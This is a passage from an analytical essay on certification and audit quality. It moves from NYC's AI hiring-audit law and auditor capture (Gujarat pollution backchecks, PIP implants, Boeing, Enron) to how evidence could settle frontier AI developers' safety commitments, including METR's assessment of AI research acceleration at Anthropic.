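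Gerchick and colleagues identified 25 audit reports from 2023 but found a 2024 follow-up for only 13, although the law requires a new audit each year while an employer uses the tool. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. One auditor stated that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

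Both of the failures Bromley and Powell describe appear here. An employer that hides its audit isn't following the rule, while one that publishes a ratio calculated from random numbers may be following it without telling applicants anything about how the tool will treat them. Nobody knows whether discrimination has risen or fallen since 2023, because the city didn't collect figures on these tools before the law and still doesn't know which employers use them.

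### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The city waited for job applicants to complain, but an applicant rarely knows that a tool made the decision. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of the law's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff posed as complainants and called 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one call in which the caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

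The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, some involving the auditors' independence or the data they used. City officials hadn't followed their own procedure for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so they left out the employers most likely to be hiding a bad result.

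The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and didn't have the resources to do much more. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, though their account of the main findings matches DLA Piper's.

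The department has since become more ambitious. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC, took over as commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff, including a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

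More inspectors could catch employers that ignore the law, but they couldn't do much about the second bank, which gave the tool a weight of 30% and is legally exempt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, argues that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour meaningfully. The department wrote the narrow definition of "substantially assist" itself, so it could propose a broader one. The federal retreat from rules on unequal outcomes has also weakened one of the threats meant to deter bad ratios, although applicants can still sue.

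### What the better schemes had in common

The evidence doesn't support having certifiers measure results and ignore procedures. Injuries fell under OHSAS 18001, which dealt with procedures, while Local Law 144, which requires numerical results, has had little visible effect.

Workplace injuries and unfair AI decisions differ in who notices the harm. When a worker loses a finger, the employer knows at once and pays through lost working days and higher insurance premiums, so a good procedure for preventing injuries helps the employer as well as the worker. When a hiring tool wrongly rejects someone, the applicant bears the loss and the employer may never find out. I therefore expect ISO/IEC 42001 to do more to reduce failures that cost the certified company money, such as outages, than to reduce unfair rejections. Nobody has yet tested this with data comparable to the injury data.

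Whether certification changes conduct also depends on the assessor's evidence. *AI Certification* recommends continuous assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. The Accord did this with engineers who could recognize a dangerous column, while TRUSTe did little of it.

A bad result also has to have consequences. Factories under the Accord could lose their customers, whereas TRUSTe had reportedly withdrawn only two certificates in its first ten years. CDEI observes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where the law imposes firm safety requirements. Those industries also investigate accidents thoroughly and have decades of engineering experience, so their safety can't be credited to certification alone. The evidence from the other schemes is also limited, because they differ in too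 many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single feature.

New York's experience shows more clearly than the older schemes that a company shouldn't decide for itself whether it needs an audit. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency for a public archive, which would stop them from quietly replacing or deleting old results. The city could go further and require each large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. The statement would also disclose how much weight the employer gives to any score. An inspector could then check the statement against the employer's software contracts, and filing neither document would itself be a violation.

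## When assessors depend on those they assess

Even if New York employers had to file every audit, they would still choose and pay the firms that audit them. *Certifier capture* occurs when an assessor serves the interests of those it assesses, usually because they pay or choose it. An auditor can write a misleading report without taking bribes or lying, by giving a valued client the benefit of every doubt.

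### How an assessor becomes dependent

The simplest form of dependence is a fee paid by the company being assessed. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes Strobl and Xia's comparison of credit ratings from two agencies that rated the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency that companies paid seemed to have more business at stake.

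Competition makes this worse. Suppose four out of five honest assessors would fail a borderline factory. If the factory can choose its assessor, it can hire the fifth, who will then attract other borderline clients. The strict assessors lose work even though nobody has acted dishonestly.

People also move between assessors and the companies they assess. The chief accounting officer of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, had previously worked for its auditor, Arthur Andersen. An auditor who hopes for a job with a client may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has already taken such a job knows what former colleagues will check.

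Andersen audited Enron and also sold it consulting services. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron paid about $27 million for the consulting and $25 million for the auditing. Andersen's auditors were therefore examining arrangements their own firm had helped design, and a harsh report could have cost the firm both fees.

The last route to dependence is a lack of expertise or access, which forces an assessor to rely on the client's account. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny it access to the next model. This pressure would remain even if a charity paid the evaluator's whole budget.

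### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on capture comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, certain factories there have had to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney smoke, and reports to the state regulator.

The High Court of Gujarat, which introduced the scheme, had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Members of an audit team needed relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

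Factories typically paid about 24,000 rupees (then nearly $500) for an audit, but proper measurements at a textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported. The regulator thought the reports were useless and gave them little more than a formal review.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. They randomly chose 233 for a reform with four parts:

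- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

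The other 240 factories stayed in the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of these factories, without warning their auditors.

The readings for soot and dust in chimney smoke show how the usual system worked. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 73% of factories were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, where a reading looks plausible and attracts little attention. The engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported 7% of factories above the limit, while the engineers found 59%.

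The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | About 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | About 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. But auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of the soot and dust readings just under the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

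About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the overall difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

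The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest, and many of them stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits therefore changed conduct where the regulator was already willing to punish.

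### Which part of the reform worked

The sample was too small to test the four parts separately, so the experiment establishes only that the package worked. The evidence on each part is weaker:

| Part | Separate evidence |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | None |
| Backchecks | Tentative. Audit firms reported more accurately on factories in the usual system if the engineers had recently backchecked one of their clients. |
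| Pay for accuracy | Fairly good, but not experimental. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the reformed group when the bonuses began. |

Something else could have changed at the start of the second year, but it would have had to affect only the reformed group.

Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. The average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 more. An auditor who expected no checks could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

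Random assignment and central payment may still have been essential. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win work, even with backchecks. If auditors were assigned but their fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, they would still have a reason to skip the measurements.

The experiment also rules out lack of skill as an explanation for the false reports. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms reported higher pollution under the reformed system than under the usual one, so they knew how to measure it.

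### PIP and the missing gel

TÜV Rheinland, a German assessment company, was the notified body for the French implant maker PIP. It approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval several times. From 2004 it also certified the design of the implants.

PIP's approved design specified a gel from the supplier Nusil, but the company began using another gel in October 2002. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes a discrepancy that an auditor could have noticed in PIP's records for 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants but bought no Nusil gel. PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but left the Nusil records accurate. TÜV Rheinland's auditors examined the purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009 but didn't pursue the discrepancy.

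The auditors gave notice of their visits, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical device directive of the time. In February 2017 the Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties.

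The Court did not decide whether TÜV Rheinland was liable (Mezher, 2017, *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*). The law firm Taylor Wessing (2017) warned that national courts would apply different rules to that question. Schmitt lost in Germany in June 2017, but claimants in the French litigation won.

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, but an appeal court overturned the judgment. In 2018 the Cour de cassation revived the dispute and sent it to another appeal court, as the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts. According to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019), the Cour de cassation reasoned that the auditors should have investigated further because they had stated that they checked PIP's records of raw materials.

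In February 2021 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence upheld two later Toulon judgments against the company. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others because they hadn't shown they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). At the €3,000 each reported in DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the accepted claims came to about €40 million.

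On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties, but overturned the damages ruling. The appeal court had held the company responsible for implants sold from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The case went to an appeal court in Lyon along with others, including claims by more than 200 women in Sweden that a court in Versailles had rejected (*Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*, Le Quotidien du Médecin). *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) reports that the Cour de cassation ruled twice more in 2024 that the certifier could be liable, because inspections it should have made could have revealed the defect.

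TÜV Rheinland defends itself in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) by saying that PIP deceived it with extensive false documents and that the criminal courts found it was a victim of the fraud. It also says its job was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished implants.

Both the criminal and the civil findings can be right, since a victim of fraud can also be careless, but neither shows capture. PIP paid TÜV Rheinland, and fear of losing a customer might explain why nobody asked about the missing gel, but so might inattention. A salaried government inspector who had the same instructions and gave the same advance notice could have missed it too. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation addressed the limited remit by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples.

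### Boeing's own certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents a flight control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long let Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that, by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts itself. The employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. In an internal survey, 39% reported "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts who objected.

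This is stronger evidence of capture than the PIP case, because the people doing the assessment described the pressure themselves. The survey doesn't prove that pressure caused the mistakes with MCAS, though. Deception also played a part. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about how MCAS worked. (A jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.)

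Boeing's certifiers were its own employees, so the case is more relevant to AI developers who approve their own safety cases and offers little evidence about third parties paid by their clients. It also does not show that delegation always fails. The FAA used delegation for decades while commercial flying became exceptionally safe, and Boeing's engineers often knew more about the aircraft than the regulator did. But the FAA needed enough expertise of its own to recognise when Boeing's engineers were wrong. In 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened protection for whistleblowers.

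### Accreditation and rotation

Accreditation can keep out incompetent assessors. In Gujarat the auditors were qualified and regularly recertified, yet they reported false readings until their incentives changed. The regulator could have disqualified them, but without backchecks it couldn't reliably tell which ones to punish. Accreditation is therefore a sensible minimum, and it is more useful if the accreditor repeats some of the assessor's measurements as well as examining its procedures.

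Rotation is supposed to stop auditors from getting too close to a client. Gujarat's three-year limit evidently failed to do this, because auditors who had to leave one factory still needed another to choose them, and a reputation for leniency is as useful for finding new clients as for keeping old ones. Rotation would work better if someone other than the client chose the next auditor.

Changing auditors has a drawback, because each new auditor has to learn how the client works. For financial audits and other complex work, Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments might need to last longer than a year. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of audit firms after the Enron scandal, but Congress didn't adopt it.

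### Who else could pay

Pooled funding addresses the problem of companies paying their own assessors. If every company pays into a common fund and a neutral body assigns the assessors, an assessor doesn't lose its next job for writing a harsh report. The common fund and the neutral assignment are both necessary. If companies still choose their assessors, they can shop for a lenient one even when the fund pays.

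Brundage and colleagues suggest that money for AI audits could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors, or a levy on the industry. They recommend more research instead of choosing one, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. Several contributors belong to organisations that assess AI, so they have a stake in how audits are funded.

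Insurers have the same reason to want accurate results as the boiler insurers did, but only for losses they have agreed to cover. An insurer whose policy is capped at $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $2 billion or $200 billion.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a system for AI that is close to the Gujarat model. Industry fees would be pooled, and accredited auditors would be assigned neutrally. The fee scheme would be voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide might stay out unless the law or their customers gave them a strong reason to join.

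Neutral assignment isn't a complete solution either. It wouldn't have required TÜV Rheinland's auditors to visit PIP unannounced, and it doesn't help an assessor who can't access the evidence.

### Inspecting and suing the assessors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, its inspections have repeatedly found carelessness and box-ticking among auditors. The inspections have exposed real problems but haven't eliminated them.

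Some evidence suggests that inspection helps. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't because their countries refused to admit its inspectors. Auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' financial controls and more often expressed doubt that a client would survive. The countries differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide.

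PCAOB inspectors mainly review an auditor's files after the audit. The engineers in Gujarat measured the smoke again, and good paperwork is less help in passing that kind of check. An inspector of AI assessors could similarly rerun a random sample of their tests on the same version of the model.

Liability makes an assessor pay for at least some of the harm it should have prevented, but it can work slowly. In the PIP litigation, more than 13 years after the fraud was discovered, the French courts had settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but were still deciding what it owed.

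The 2017 rule could also give an advantage to assessors that check less. A notified body must investigate further only if it has signs of a problem, and the French courts relied on the fact that the auditors had looked at the purchasing records. An assessor that never opened them might argue that it had seen no warning. A clear duty to check certain records would remove that advantage.

Damages are also of little use if the assessor can't pay them. TÜV Rheinland is a large company, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has 15 to 20 staff. Without insurance, one large judgment could bankrupt an assessor of that size and leave most victims uncompensated. Careful assessors might also avoid the riskiest developers for fear of such a judgment.

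### The case for letting clients pay

A great advantage of client payment is that it scales. Manufacturers put the UL mark on about 22 billion products a year, and no government pays for all that testing. When demand for a new kind of test grows, laboratories can hire engineers without waiting for a legislature to fund them. They can also offer higher salaries than a public agency, so their staff may understand the product better. Brundage and colleagues expect demand to produce qualified AI auditors in the same way, but they add that other industries often needed legal mandates to get every company to take part.

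Defenders also argue that reputation keeps assessors honest, because a mark nobody trusts is worthless. There is some support for this even in Gujarat, where Duflo and colleagues found in a companion paper that auditors with a record of accuracy could charge somewhat more. In the workplace safety research described earlier, certifiers also depended on client fees, yet injuries fell after certification.

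Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had strong reason to guard its reputation, but that did not protect Enron's investors. The firm collapsed in 2002, but by then the partners who approved Enron's accounts had been earning fees from the company for years.

Having clients pay their assessors seems safest when someone else will soon discover a bad assessment and can trace it to the assessor. If a certified heater catches fire, the owner, the insurer and the retailer all have a reason to find out why. But people living downstream from textile factories in Gujarat couldn't tell which factory had polluted the river, let alone which auditor had invented the readings.

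The Gujarat reform was also affordable. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300. An AI audit would cost far more, but backchecks could limit the expense in the same way because they need to cover only a fraction of an assessor's work. A developer could still pay for most of its assessments if it didn't choose the assessor and neither of them knew which results someone else would check.

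## Turning frontier safety commitments into claims that evidence can settle

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because the engineers could measure the same smoke again. AI developers' promises about their most powerful models are rarely about anything so easy to measure. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung and xAI, made around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

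Each company promised to publish a framework explaining when severe risks from its models would be "deemed intolerable" and how it would keep them below that level. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, reported that the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards couldn't do this.

Each company decides which risks are intolerable, as the law firm Freshfields explains in its summary. Governments may advise on the thresholds, but the commitments set no common limit. An assessor could check whether a company published its framework by the early 2025 deadline, but two companies could accept very different levels of risk and both keep their commitments.

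### One framework from promise to decision

Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, before the summit. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It contains several *capability thresholds*, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that faster research could very quickly bring the other dangers in the policy, such as help with biological weapons.

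Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to progress at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly explains much of the change. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

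Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At double the rate, it would achieve the equivalent of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in a year.

The whole path from promise to decision looks like this:

| Step | What Anthropic has written | Measurable or a matter of judgement? |
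|---|---|---|
| Promise | Manage catastrophic risks so that the benefits of its models exceed their costs | Judgement |
| Threshold | Double the earlier rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | The factor of two is a number, but the baseline, the forecast and the cause need judgement |
| Evaluation | No fixed test; one measure is growth on a capability index | Measurable once someone has chosen the index, the models and the period |
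| Safeguards | Logs of all critical development work, tests of the models' behaviour, research on security, outside review of risk reports | Whether Anthropic has done most of these is measurable; whether they are enough is a judgement |
| Decision | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks | Judgement |

The safeguards are the easiest part to audit. For example, Anthropic plans to keep logs of every critical activity in developing its models, so an auditor could pick training runs at random and ask for their logs. "Significant" projects to explore new kinds of security are harder to assess, because nobody has defined how large or successful a project has to be.

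The criteria for this decision used to be more definite. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds. It could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold after putting the required safeguards in place and testing the model again. An assessor would have had to judge what was "far enough", but could have checked the rest.

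In February 2026 Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it couldn't commit to following the recommendations on its own. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The argument is serious, but it is in tension with the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for what competitors do. The separation also gives an assessor less to check, since Anthropic can miss an industry recommendation without breaking its own policy.

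On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. To certify that the pause achieved this, an assessor would need to know which measures had fallen behind and what would count as catching up.

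The policy also changes often. Anthropic has issued nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised threshold for AI research among the recent changes. Updating the thresholds is reasonable when models improve quickly, but a certificate would have to name the version it applied to.

### A threshold met by forecast

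On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold for AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing, which bases the finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what Anthropic had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

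Including forecasts in the threshold makes sense if the safeguards take months to build, because a company that waited to observe the doubling might start too late. No one can test a new forecast's accuracy right away, but an assessor could confirm when Anthropic made it and what data it used, then compare it with the results a year later. If the company published a forecast every quarter for two years, outsiders could score all eight by the end of the third year.

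Outsiders also have less reason to doubt a company that says it has crossed a threshold than one that says it hasn't, since crossing it brings extra duties. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said it hadn't crossed one, writing that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two.

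METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with that figure but misleading, because few readers would have guessed that the company was so close to two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

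In May, METR (2026) had found a more basic problem with Anthropic's previous report, from February: the evidence didn't adequately support the company's case. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised its sample size and the framing of its questions. Much of the other evidence wasn't public, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes, so most outsiders couldn't have checked it.

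### Measuring whether progress has doubled

METR's staff then spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about 15 employees, and accepted no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models. METR also saw internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

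The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared growth in this score since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 until then:

| Analysis | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
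| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

The threshold of 2 lies inside the confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Testing laboratories have the same problem when a reading falls close to a legal limit, and ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that issues a verdict to have a *decision rule* for dealing with the uncertainty. Anthropic's definition of the threshold doesn't include one. With this interval, the company would fail if it had to prove that progress had not doubled, and so would its critics if they had to prove that it had.

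The estimate also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7 and that adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. An assessor who could test only released models would therefore have found slower progress. Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

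Another difficulty is that the policy compares today's progress with a time when AI contributed little to research, and METR's earlier period may not be such a time. If AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, it accounted for some of the progress in that period too, and the true ratio is higher than 1.9.

METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration AI had caused, and its rough, very uncertain guess was 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to compare Anthropic with a company that had the same people and computers but no AI assistance. The policy avoids this problem by requiring only that it be "plausible" that AI is responsible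 for much of the doubling, a condition that almost any company whose researchers use AI all day would meet.

Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't repeat its reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and the report states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is a legitimate concern when the subject is how to do AI research faster. Two boiler inspectors could settle a disagreement by redoing Fairbairn's calculation, but a second assessor here would need the same access METR had.

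Experts who apply the threshold don't agree either. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Anthropic bases its own claim to have crossed the threshold only on what it expects. The difference has little practical effect, since either an observed or an expected doubling is enough under the policy, but whether a certificate said that Anthropic had *observed* a doubling would depend on who signed it.

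### Three companies with different measures

A company can describe the same acceleration with very different numbers. Cotra shows why with a simple model of AI research, which can be applied to Anthropic's own example. Suppose computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, and computing power keeps growing at that rate. To reach the 81-fold total in one year, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years' worth of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3).

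Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the square root of each. Researchers would then have to work nine times as fast to triple that speed without more computing power. A company could truthfully describe the same speedup from AI as doubling its overall progress, tripling its algorithmic progress or making its researchers nine times as fast.

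Cotra estimates that the speed-up in labour is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because good ideas get harder to find. This is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff report informally, but METR's criticism of the February survey is a reason not to rely much on the match. Different assumptions about how much experiments matter would also change the estimate.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, inferred from this increase that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the inference.

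OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, concentrates on how the company's researchers use agents. It announced that OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI acknowledged that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, and that its supply of computing power had also grown.

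A November report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers further measures, including the company's own version of the Epoch index. In its best-known result, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks had changed, so researchers may simply have got better at choosing what to delegate.

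Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If easy tasks rise from 5% to 43% of the total, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. Success rates at OpenAI do differ this widely between tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a rate of 79% for checking training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models. The mix of tasks could also have become harder, in which case the agents improved by more than the headline figure suggests.

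Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about its own work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that AI hadn't significantly accelerated its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI that helps to build its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements don't necessarily conflict, because AI could be a major factor in the lab's progress without making that progress faster than before, but an assessor would still want to know which statement the company would sign.

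| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Growth on its capability index | About 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Google DeepMind | Growth on its capability index | Steady |
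| Google DeepMind | Code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% |

Anthropic's 26% and Google DeepMind's 88% measure different things. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and counts a task as led by Claude even when a person supervised it. Google DeepMind's 88% would include a change that a person contributed to.

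No certifier could turn these figures into one verdict on whether AI has dramatically accelerated research at the three companies. Even the two capability indexes may cover different benchmarks, models and periods. The companies' thresholds differ too. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at a generation's worth of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lab moving twice as fast as before would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

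OpenAI has called for shared standards of measurement. An outside body could keep a secret set of research tasks and run them every quarter on each company's best internal model, with the same time and computing budget. The results would be comparable, though they wouldn't show how much of a company's progress was due to AI. The outside body would also need to replace the tasks regularly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

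### What 300 clean trials prove

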